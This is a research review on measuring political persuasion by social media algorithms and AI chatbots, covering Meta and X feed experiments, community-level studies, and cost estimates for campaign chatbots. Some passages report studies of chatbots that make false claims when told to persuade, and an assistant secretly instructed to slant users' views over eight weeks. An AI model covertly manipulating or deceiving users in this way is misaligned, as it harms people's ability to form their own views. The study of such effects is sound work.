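Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with Facebook's usual algorithm from September 24 to December 23, 2020, but the usual algorithm changed during that time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues' published study didn't report these measures.

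Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent from Election Day until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The emergency measures may therefore have caused some of that gap.

As a rough estimate, if the 24 percent drop lasted from Election Day to the end of the experiment, it covered 51 of the 91 days and lowered the algorithmic feed's average by about 13 percent. Without the drop, Facebook's normal algorithm would still have shown people about 32 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41 percent less. This assumes that the measures didn't affect the chronological feed and that both studies meant the same thing by "untrustworthy", though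 their definitions differed slightly.

The original researchers stand by their methods and results, according to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* (2024). They say they always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested, and they acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The editors of *Science*, which published the study, still ran an editorial warning that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

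The criticism is stronger for what people saw than for what they came to think, because Bagchi and colleagues measured how often people viewed news articles and had no data on polarization. If the 63 measures also made the algorithmic feed less polarizing, switching it off would have affected polarization less than in an ordinary year. Researchers can't easily check this by leaving out the affected weeks, because the public doesn't know when most of the measures took effect.

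A newer study from the same collaboration raises a similar question. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that most users saw little from sources that repeatedly post falsehoods, and that removing those sources from their feeds didn't measurably change their beliefs. The article warns that platforms may use this result to exonerate themselves. If Meta had already made such sources less visible during the election, the researchers had less to remove.

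Chatbot companies also change their products without warning, and a new version can be more persuasive than the last, as a newer version of GPT-4o was in the British policy experiments. A long study of a commercial chatbot could therefore lose its stable comparison partway through. Velez and colleagues avoided this by running their own assistant, which let them offer the same models to every group. Their results may still become outdated when stronger models appear.

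### Switching an algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments mostly took something away from people who had used Facebook or Instagram for years. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with Duolingo, a language-learning app. If long-time users stopped for a week, they would speak the language about as well as before, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing.

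Effects that outlast their cause are an example of hysteresis, in which a system's present state depends on its history. Someone who became hostile to the other party over ten years of reading Facebook may stay hostile after six weeks without it. A short withdrawal can even have the opposite effect from a long one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that a two-week study of people giving up cigarettes would mostly find irritability and weight gain.

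Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In July 2023 they recruited active American users of X through the survey company YouGov. About 76 percent were using the algorithmic feed, and 24 percent had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some people switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

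| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views on policy and current events, in the conservative direction | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| People in a hundred who called investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| People in a hundred with a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| People in a hundred who followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |
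| Partisanship and affective polarization | About 0 SD (not significant) | About 0 SD (not significant) |

People who switched the algorithm off moved 0.02 SD in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04. If switching it off reversed the effect of switching it on, they should have moved about 0.12 SD in the liberal direction. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The accounts people followed may be one reason for this. X's algorithm showed users more conservative posts and more posts from political activists, and people who switched it on started following more conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, even their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw posts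 from them.

This could help explain why switching off Facebook's algorithm in 2020 had so little effect, but Gauthier and colleagues tested X, which people use more for politics and whose algorithm may reflect its owner's preferences. Like the Meta studies, their experiment found no change in affective polarization in either direction. It did find changes in people's views of current issues, which may be easier to shift over seven weeks than their feelings about a party.

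The researchers also didn't assign people's starting feeds. Users of the chronological feed were older, more often had a college education and more often used X for serious news. The results held after the researchers reweighted the groups to resemble each other, but people who had chosen to avoid the algorithm may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure. Many of them had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since it was X's default. A cleaner test would randomly give some new users the algorithm and later switch it off for a random half of them.

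Most chatbot persuasion experiments add an influence instead of removing one, so they largely avoid the problem of withdrawal. But like the platform experiments, they are short, and the longest political trial so far lasted eight weeks. Withdrawal will become a problem if researchers start paying people to give up chatbots, because a month without ChatGPT couldn't reveal how three years of using it had changed someone's views.

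### When everyone's feed changes

The Meta experiments changed participants' feeds but left almost everyone else's the same. If social media affects people partly through one another, the experiments may have missed some of its effects.

Suppose all 10,000 people in a town use a feed algorithm that rewards insults. Politicians and neighbours learn to insult the other party, which makes everyone 10 points colder towards that party on a 100-point scale. Researchers then switch the algorithm off for 100 people. These people still read posts by neighbours who write to suit the algorithm, and still meet them at work, so they remain 10 points colder, as does the control group. The researchers find no difference between the groups, which is a correct measurement of the effect of changing one person's feed. But if the whole town switched the algorithm off, insults would no longer be rewarded, and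 everyone might become 10 points warmer.

In a less extreme case, 2 of the 10 points come from a person's own feed and 8 from other people, so the experiment measures only the 2 points. Spillover can also reduce the measured difference itself when treated people pass on what they have read to friends in the control group.

Spillovers can make the effect on society larger or smaller than the effect on individuals. If two rival campaigns adopt the same persuasive tool, for example, each may win over some of the other's voters and leave the election result unchanged. A null result for individuals therefore neither rules out an effect on society nor provides evidence of one.

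Some evidence suggests that effects of this kind occur. In the 2010 Facebook voting experiment, messages produced more than four times as many extra votes among recipients' friends as among the recipients themselves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also cite research by Frimer and colleagues, who found a 23 percent rise in incivility among US politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval their uncivil posts received. If algorithms reward such posts, changing a few thousand readers' feeds would hardly affect what politicians write.

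The best solution would be to assign whole networks of friends and family to the same condition. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no social media experiment that had done this. They conclude that experiments on individuals can't reliably measure effects on society, and recommend combining these experiments with observational data and models of how people influence each other. Such models need measurements of how strong that influence is, since a modeller who assumes it is strong will estimate a large effect on society.

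Chatbot conversations are private, so changing one person's chatbot doesn't directly change what another person sees. The change can still affect other people when users repeat an argument to a friend or post a chatbot's text online. The eight-week experiment on basic income had little chance of detecting these spillovers, because its participants were spread so thinly across three states that few could have had many friends in the study.

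### Comparing whole communities

When a technology reaches some places before others, researchers can compare communities instead of individuals. Facebook, for example, opened at Harvard in February 2004, then at one college after another, and to the general public in September 2006.

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) collected the dates on which 775 US colleges got access to Facebook and linked them to a national survey of students' health, with over 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that got the technology with the change in places that didn't. Suppose the share of students reporting poor mental health rises from 20 to 26 percent at a college after Facebook arrives, and from 22 to 25 percent over the same period at a college still waiting for it. The estimated effect is the extra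 increase at the first college, 3 percentage points.

Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers compare this to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in a hundred. The effect was particularly strong among students who lived off campus and might have felt left out of what they saw their classmates doing.

The estimate includes spillovers within a college. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had about 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates, so a student's whole social circle had usually joined. The survey didn't record who had an account, and the estimate covers all students at a college with access. In the experiments where individuals left Facebook, well-being improved by an average of 0.05 SD. The two estimates measure different outcomes in different years, so the gap between them doesn't show how large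 the spillovers were.

The method depends on parallel trends: without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at both kinds of college. Colleges that got Facebook early were more selective, and their students already had worse mental health. A constant difference doesn't bias the result. But if stress was rising faster at the more selective colleges, the estimated effect of Facebook would wrongly include the resulting harm to mental health. Braghieri and colleagues checked whether the trends had differed before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time.

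*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) applied the same idea to politics. 3G was the first mobile network technology that let people browse the web freely and share videos by phone. The researchers combined data on its spread across 2,232 regions of 116 countries with surveys of 840,537 people from 2008 to 2017. In an average region, 39 percent of the population gained access during the decade. This expansion reduced the share of people with confidence in their national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent.

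The effect on votes in Europe was larger. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 countries, the average expansion of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing.

These results show that a communication technology can have large political effects across a population, but they don't isolate the effect of social media. 3G also brought news sites, messaging and the rest of the web. Some of the loss of confidence was probably justified, because the new networks helped people learn about real corruption. Confidence fell only where governments didn't censor the internet. Approval of the government rose in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland.

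Guriev and colleagues had to rule out that regions with new networks were changing for other reasons. They found no decline in approval before 3G arrived, and no effect on confidence in the local police, whose work people can judge without the internet. They also used regional differences in lightning, because frequent strikes make mobile networks more expensive to run and so slowed the spread of 3G. This check works if lightning affects opinions of the government only through mobile coverage, so it would fail if, for example, storms also caused power cuts that people blamed on the government.

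Even a sound comparison between communities can miss effects on a whole country. If Facebook had changed national television news in 2005, students at colleges without Facebook would have watched the same news, so the comparison would subtract that change along with every other national trend. Such estimates include local spillovers but mostly exclude national ones.

Chatbots offer fewer chances for this kind of study, because a website that opens to a whole country on one day leaves no region without access to compare against. Researchers may have to look for smaller rollouts, such as a messaging app adding an assistant one region at a time. They would need to find these early, because the comparison is no longer possible once everyone has access.

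### Independence by permission

Only Meta could change thousands of Facebook feeds in 2020, so the outside academics needed its cooperation. Meta says in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full operational and intellectual independence. They took no money from Meta, though Meta paid for the research. UCD, the university of one of Bagchi's co-authors, notes that Meta supplied 12 co-authors for the chronological feed study but had no right to approve it before publication.

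Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent reporter, attending more than 500 hours of meetings and conducting 41 interviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), he stood by his conclusion that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but shouldn't be a model for future work. He called the arrangement "independence by permission". *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, in Times Higher Education, quotes him saying more strongly that this "is not independent at all".

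Wagner objects more to the choice of questions and the limits on data access than to the analysis. Meta let the academics test existing features, such as the chronological feed, but didn't let them invent new ones that might reduce polarization. They never had users' raw data on their own computers, but they could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen.

Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one case, the academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding. Either way, the omission was important because researchers need network data to study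 spillovers.

Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers expected the experiments on feeds to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing them first. Wagner accepted that there were innocent reasons for this, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But the first headlines were about how little Facebook had changed people's attitudes. Wagner also thought that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, claimed more in public than the papers supported.

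Meta's control gives little reason to doubt the measured effects, because the researchers had published their plans in advance and the academics had the final say over methods and interpretation. It is a bigger concern for the effects nobody measured, including those of feeds designed to reduce hostility.

Researchers studying chatbot persuasion depend less on companies' permission. They can pay for access to a commercial model, write its instructions and keep the conversations, as Velez and colleagues did. They still need a company's help to find out how often such persuasion happens in real use.

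### Moving hostile posts without X's help

Testing a platform's features in the real world usually requires the platform's cooperation, which is rare (CSMaP, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, 2025). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's feeds on X without its cooperation, using a browser extension that intercepted posts before they appeared on the screen (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025).

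The method also let the researchers target particular content. A language model scored every political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. They recruited Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024 and left their feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added more hostile posts to the feeds of another. Each of these groups had its own control group, whose feeds stayed unchanged.

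An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), gives the results for the 1,256 people who finished. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. Both confidence intervals nearly reach zero, but if neither change had any effect, two results this strong in the expected directions would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tries.

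Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. This comparison makes a small change sound dramatic. The final survey took place only a day after the experiment, and by then anger and sadness, which had changed while people were scrolling, showed no significant difference. Warmth towards the other party might also return to normal within days, as it mostly did after the chats with a simulated Republican. If a platform adopted the new ranking permanently, though, users would continue to be exposed to it.

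The X experiment may have found an effect where Meta's did not because it removed more of the content that makes people hostile. Political posts made up 32 percent of what participants saw on X, compared with about 7 percent for the median Facebook user in 2020. The researchers had also excluded people with hardly any politics in their feeds. In the group shown fewer hostile posts, the extension pushed down a median of 22 hostile posts a day. Meta's experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources, and many of those posts were probably harmless family news.

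The extension only worked in a desktop browser, so the results may not hold for people who use X on their phones. It also changed only the participants' feeds, so the experiment couldn't measure what would happen if everyone on X saw fewer hostile posts. Demand effects seem less likely, since 74 percent of participants said they noticed no change in their experience.

### What outsiders can see of chatbots

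Researchers could use a similar extension to record, with permission, what people ask a commercial chatbot and what it replies. They might also change some of the replies. Such experiments would be closer to ordinary use than those with a chatbot built for research. But chatbot conversations can contain medical worries, work documents and family quarrels, so the people who agree to share them may be those who discuss unusually few private matters with chatbots.

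| Research condition | Social media | Chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What users see | Posts that many people can see | Text generated for one person |
| Contact between users | Built into the service | Mostly outside the service |
| How outsiders can run an experiment | Change feeds with a browser extension | Run their own assistant on a commercial or open model |
| How outsiders can check content | Collect public posts | Send test questions |
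| Who holds records of ordinary use | The platform, though some posts are public | The provider, unless users share their conversations |

Researchers can study social media through public posts, without seeing anyone's private account. They can classify a news article once and then count how many people saw or shared it. But a chatbot may word its answer differently each time and adapt it to what it knows about the user. An auditor can ask about a tax policy a thousand times from test accounts and find no slant, even though the chatbot gives a slanted answer to people who have mentioned their small business. To find the slant, the auditor would have to guess that it depends on owning a business, or get records of real conversations.

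Most people use one of a few chatbots, so auditors have few products to test. But if a company gives a new version to everyone on the same day, researchers have no untreated group for comparison, and outsiders may not know that anything changed.

A provider could solve this by giving a new version to randomly chosen towns first and surveying residents of every town, including those who don't use the chatbot. Such an experiment would measure local spillovers and could run for a year or more. But the provider would control both the treatment and the records, so outside researchers would again depend on a company's permission.

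## How is an effect per conversation turned into an estimate for a population?

Researchers can estimate how far a persuasive chatbot would move a whole population by multiplying its effect on the people it reaches by the share of the population it reaches and the share of the effect that lasts. If 5 percent of people have a conversation that moves them 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 40 percent of the effect remains when they make their decision, average opinion moves by 0.2 points. Opposing persuaders can cancel some or all of this shift, and some of what remains might have happened without the chatbot.

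### The calculation

The full formula is:

population shift = reach × effect × retention × balance − displaced effect

- Reach is the share of the population that has the conversation.
- Effect is the average immediate change among those people.
- Retention is the share of that change that remains when people vote or decide.
- Balance is 1 if only one side uses chatbots and 0 if both sides use equally persuasive ones equally often.
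- Displaced effect is how far average opinion would have moved anyway, through whatever the chatbot replaced.

If there is no opposing campaign and the conversations displace nothing, the estimated shift in the example is 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. If two campaigns split the conversations 60 to 40, the balance is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which reduces the shift to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 points.

To illustrate displacement, suppose a campaign without an opponent paid for its chatbot by cancelling an advertisement. If the ad would have reached 40 percent of people and moved them by half a point, and 40 percent of that effect would have lasted, it would have shifted average opinion by 0.08 points. The campaign therefore gains only 0.12 points from the switch. If the ad had moved its viewers by 1.25 points, an eighth of the chatbot's effect, the campaign would have gained nothing.

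Doubling any one of the first four inputs doubles the first part of the formula, so the one we know least about adds the most uncertainty to that part. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example.

| Input | Low value | High value | Population shift, in scale points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | 0.4% (people who saw an ad for a political chatbot and typed something to it) | 13% (UK voters who asked a chatbot about the 2024 election) | 0.02 to 0.52 |
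| Effect | 2.5 points (US presidential candidates) | 15.9 points (the most promising British conversations) | 0.05 to 0.32 |
| Retention | 14% (ten months later) | 100% (a decision right after the chat) | 0.07 to 0.50 |
| Balance | 0 (evenly matched sides) | 1 (no opponent) | 0 to 0.20 |

Reach varies more than thirtyfold, while effect and retention each vary six- or sevenfold. The high value for reach is also generous, because those UK voters wanted information and weren't looking for an argument. Balance is the only input that can reduce the shift to zero, or reverse it if the other side has more conversations.

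The formula leaves out spillovers, and the example assumes that people who choose to chat respond like paid participants.

A shift of 0.2 points on an attitude scale gives little information about votes, so it helps to repeat the calculation with people who change sides. On basic income, the open conversation tested by Velez and colleagues changed the side of 21 people in a hundred. If it reached 5 percent of the population and 40 percent of the effect lasted, 0.42 people in a hundred would change sides, or about one in 240. For the 2024 presidential election, the chats changed voting intentions by at most about 3 people in a hundred. With the same reach, and if a third of that effect lasted, the result would be at most about one voter in 2,000.

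Researchers also run this calculation backwards, from a change in a population to the effect on each person reached. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow set out a standard formula for this in 2010. It divides the change by the share of people reached, and again by the share who weren't already doing what the message asked. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric that assigns blame, uses the formula to interpret an effect on donations. If the rhetoric reached everyone it could have, it persuaded 0.94 percent of them. If it reached only a tenth of them, it persuaded 9.45 percent of those it reached. The data fit both answers equally well, so the estimate of how persuasive the rhetoric was depends on a guess about how many people it reached.

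### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. These figures are from the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026, as reported by Hedrih (2026) in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* The estimate combines two survey experiments (10,417 participants in total) with a small test of how much it costs to get people to talk to a political chatbot.

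In the first experiment, a chatbot argued to some participants that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case. The chatbot and the video each moved people by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and both effects had fallen to about 0.2 points after five weeks. Measured as people who changed sides, the effect was about 13 in 100 at first and 5 in 100 later. The second experiment used a newer model, campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and three different issues. Chatbots and ads were again about equally persuasive overall, though the ad was more persuasive than the chatbot on the issue of transgender people's use of restrooms.

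The researchers then spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to chat. The ads were seen by 14,523 accounts, of which 650 clicked and 55 sent at least one message. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If 5 in 100 conversations persuade somebody for at least five weeks, each persuaded voter costs about $74, close to the top of the published range. Offering people $1 to chat reduced the cost per persuaded voter to $53, and recruiting through Prolific reduced it to $48.

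These figures include every conversation in which the user typed at least one message, but the median participant in the experiments typed four. Of the people offered $1, 59 percent typed no messages. Counting only conversations with at least two messages would raise the cost from $53 to about $73.

The $100 estimate for traditional campaigning depends on a much more pessimistic assumption. Political practitioners told the researchers that showing a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip costs about $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. If the ad persuaded 5 in every 100 viewers, as it did in the experiment, each persuaded voter would cost $1. But people pay less attention to an ad at home, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. Chen and colleagues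 used the lowest, partly because real campaigns often have minimal effects, and this raised the cost per persuaded voter from $1 to $100.

They didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all. The table shows what happens when ads and chatbots lose the same share of their effect.

| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Cost per persuaded voter, ads | Cost per persuaded voter, chatbots |
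| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $1 | $48–75 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–540 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,500 |

The published comparison uses the ad figure from the bottom row and the chatbot figures from the top row. Within each row, ads are about 50 to 75 times cheaper than chatbots. At Google's own prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, ads would be even cheaper.

Assuming that chatbots and ads lose the same share of their effect probably underestimates chatbots, because someone who types a reply must be paying some attention, while someone who sees an ad may be looking at another screen. But even if ads keep only 1 percent of their effect, chatbots have to keep between 48 and 75 percent of theirs to match ads on cost. If ads keep 14 percent, chatbots can't match them even by keeping all of theirs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real effect, since the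 people they recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than those recruited through Meta. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are a cheaper way to persuade voters.

The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result. The experiment behind the figure of 5 in a hundred measured opinions on benefits for immigrant students, and someone can change their mind about tuition fees without changing their vote.

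The estimate also depends on how many people a campaign can reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. Chen and colleagues calculate that a Meta ad shown to 130 million adults would persuade 57,000, while a month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million viewers and persuade 21,000. The YouTube figure again assumes that 99 percent of the effect disappears. If 14 percent remained, as the median expert estimated, the figure would be 294,000. The Meta figure assumes that 130 million people would respond like the 8,253 who saw the test ad, which came from a university and may have seemed more trustworthy than a campaign's ad.

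Newer chatbots may compare better with ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the test in August 2025 with four newer models. On the tuition question, the chatbots won over 20.3 people in a hundred, compared with 13.5 for a short ad. If that advantage held outside the survey, it would cut the cost of chatbot persuasion by about a third relative to ads.

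However, the chatbot in the earlier study's second experiment had also won over 20.3 people in a hundred on this question, while the ad had won over 19.1. The gap widened in the new study because the ad did worse, not because the chatbots did better. The two samples differed, so the models may still have improved, but the new result is weak evidence that they did. It also depends on a single ad, because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the minimum wage ad.

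### Why reach matters more than skill

Ben Tappin, who co-authored the studies comparing AI and human persuaders, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused on how persuasive messages are, when the number of people who see them matters more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A weakly persuasive video seen by a million people will therefore usually change more minds than a highly persuasive one seen by 10,000.

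Research on political advertising supports the second half of this argument. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 randomized experiments in which political ads had small effects that varied little with the message, sender, audience or context. Coppock (2025), in *Notes on attention*, concludes that if every message works about equally well on people who are listening, the obvious next question is what makes them listen.

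Conversations vary more in persuasiveness than ads do. In the contests against human persuaders, AI was about three times as persuasive as random laypeople. But that difference is still small compared with the thirtyfold range for reach. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also sees getting people's attention as harder than persuading them.

A weak form of persuasion can matter as much as a strong one if it reaches more people. The eight weeks of covert argument moved people by 0.034 SD on average, including those who never received the argument. If half of all adults used an assistant with the same hidden instruction and responded like the study's participants, average opinion would move by 0.017 SD. An openly persuasive chat with an effect of 0.36 SD would move it by 0.018 SD if it reached 5 percent of adults. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey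 experiments probably overstate the danger, but that conclusion applies better to campaign chatbots than to a slanted assistant that already has a large audience.

Efforts to reach more people can also attract those who are harder to persuade. Coppock describes an experiment by Andrew Trexler in which headlines that stressed conflict or used clickbait attracted people who follow politics closely but put off those who don't. If inattentive people are easier to persuade, a campaign using such headlines would gain many readers but persuade few of them.

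### What the chatbot replaces

The displaced effect is the hardest input to measure, because the activity the chatbot replaced didn't happen. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that a chatbot's effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. In one experiment he describes, people who spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3 became less lonely than people who watched YouTube, but no less lonely than people who talked with a stranger online. So the chatbot would seem to reduce loneliness if it replaced watching YouTube, but make no difference if it replaced talking with a stranger.

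How much a campaign chatbot adds depends on whether and how the campaign would otherwise have reached the same voters. If it wouldn't have reached them, the whole effect of the conversation counts. If it would have sent them a short text that they read to the end, the British experiments suggest that the conversation adds only about 3 points. Tappin finds mixed evidence on whether conversations persuade more than video ads. Far fewer people will chat about politics for ten minutes than will watch a 30-second ad, so a campaign that moves its whole budget from ads to chatbots could lose influence even if each conversation is more persuasive than an ad.

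Whether the change is harmful depends partly on how accurate the chatbot is compared with what it replaces. Voters might be better off if a mostly accurate chatbot replaced a misleading ad, even if the chatbot changed more minds. Chatbots instructed to persuade do make false claims, but Tappin points out that political ads don't set a high standard of accuracy either.

The European Union's AI Act has the same problem. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause people to make harmful decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's global turnover. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies what a person's decision should be compared with. A court could compare it with what the person would have decided without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or after reading something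 else, and the verdict might depend on which comparison it chose.

Researchers could find out what chatbots replace by asking people to keep time diaries or to stop using a chatbot for a while, as they did with social media. But these methods will become less informative as more people use chatbots, because the alternatives change too. For example, someone who stops using a chatbot may instead ask a friend who gets political facts from one.

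### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Studies of ordinary campaigns give reason to expect small effects on votes. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate. They then ran nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and also found an average of zero.

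Some campaigns had an effect months before the vote, but it wore off by Election Day, according to Mother Jones's account of the research. The magazine attributes the poor results to most voters simply following the party label, which fits the small effects of the chats about Trump and Harris. A campaign may therefore lose very little by replacing canvassers with chatbots in a general election, because the canvassers' effect could be close to zero.

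Some voters can be open to persuasion even when the average effect is zero. The campaign group Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters responded to its canvassers, then focused on similar people. According to a summary by Kalla and Broockman, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state than targeting based on polls and intuition. A chatbot could make such experiments cheaper by randomly varying its arguments across thousands of conversations, but the campaign would still have to survey people afterwards to learn which arguments had worked.

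### When a small average matters

A small shift can decide a close election. In a state with 5 million voters, reaching 5 percent of them takes 250,000 conversations. If 2 percent of those people switch from one candidate to the other just before they vote, the margin changes by 10,000 votes, because each of the 5,000 switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If the conversations take place a month earlier and only a third of the effect remains, the margin changes by about 3,300 votes.

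At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, 250,000 conversations would cost between $600,000 and $920,000, which a serious statewide campaign could afford. Finding enough willing people would be harder. Fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the $1 offer on Meta typed at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to all 5 million voters would produce about 44,000 conversations and change the margin by about 1,800 votes, even if the conversations took place on the eve of the election.

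One side could also have much better access to persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with the most capable systems could beat rivals who have stronger cases or more talented advocates. If both sides reach 5 percent of voters, but one side's chatbot moves them by 12 points and the other's by 9, the net shift is 0.05 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.06 points. A side with a 10-point chatbot and no opposing chatbot would gain 0.2 points, more than three times as much, so being the only side with a chatbot matters much more than having a slightly better one.

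Cheap chatbots could instead make political contests more even. US campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political ads in the 2024 election cycle. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* suggests that low-cost chatbots could let poorer campaigns offer personal contact that once required a large staff. A company that slants its own assistant is a different case, because no rival can reply inside the same conversation.

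Small effects may also matter when they occur on many issues at once. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) points out that a single ad is a tiny part of the political communication a person encounters in a lifetime. Each ad can have a negligible effect even if people's political attitudes come almost entirely from what they have seen and heard. Similarly, an assistant that leans slightly one way on taxes, housing, policing and dozens of other subjects could have a large overall effect even if its effect on each subject is small, provided that the effects add up and other sources don't counteract them.

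An experiment on any one of those subjects would probably miss the slant. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 350,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points. They would need fewer if they adjusted for people's earlier answers or combined many subjects into one measure of political outlook.

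## Do elections and influence campaigns show effects of AI persuasion?

No election or influence campaign has yet shown a clear effect of AI persuasion. In the November 2026 US midterms, few voters replied to campaigns' AI chatbots, and the party behind most of the AI-generated advertisements lost heavily. This makes a very large effect unlikely, but an election result can't show whether AI moved the vote by a few tenths of a percentage point.

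### Chatbots that text voters

The closest real-life equivalent to the experiments is a campaign chatbot that texts with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use it to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change their minds. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a human nearly always writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

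Tadepalli, citing the CBS News report, writes that only 1.7 percent of the voters targeted by one campaign responded, and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. An hour of texting can include long gaps, so these voters may have paid no more attention than someone in a ten-minute experiment.

The response rate was even lower in Wisconsin, where a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to support Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate in the April 2026 state Supreme Court election. The group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9 percent) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

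Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, gave NPR a higher figure. Santalucia said about 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. But the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. Both rates could be right if the firm texted each person several times.

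Low response rates limit how many people a chatbot can persuade, but they don't show how well it persuades those who reply. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 17,000 reply. The campaign gains about 500 voters if 3% of them change their vote, and 3,400 if 20% do. To find out which is closer, the campaign would need a comparison group, because many of those who reply may have supported its candidate already.

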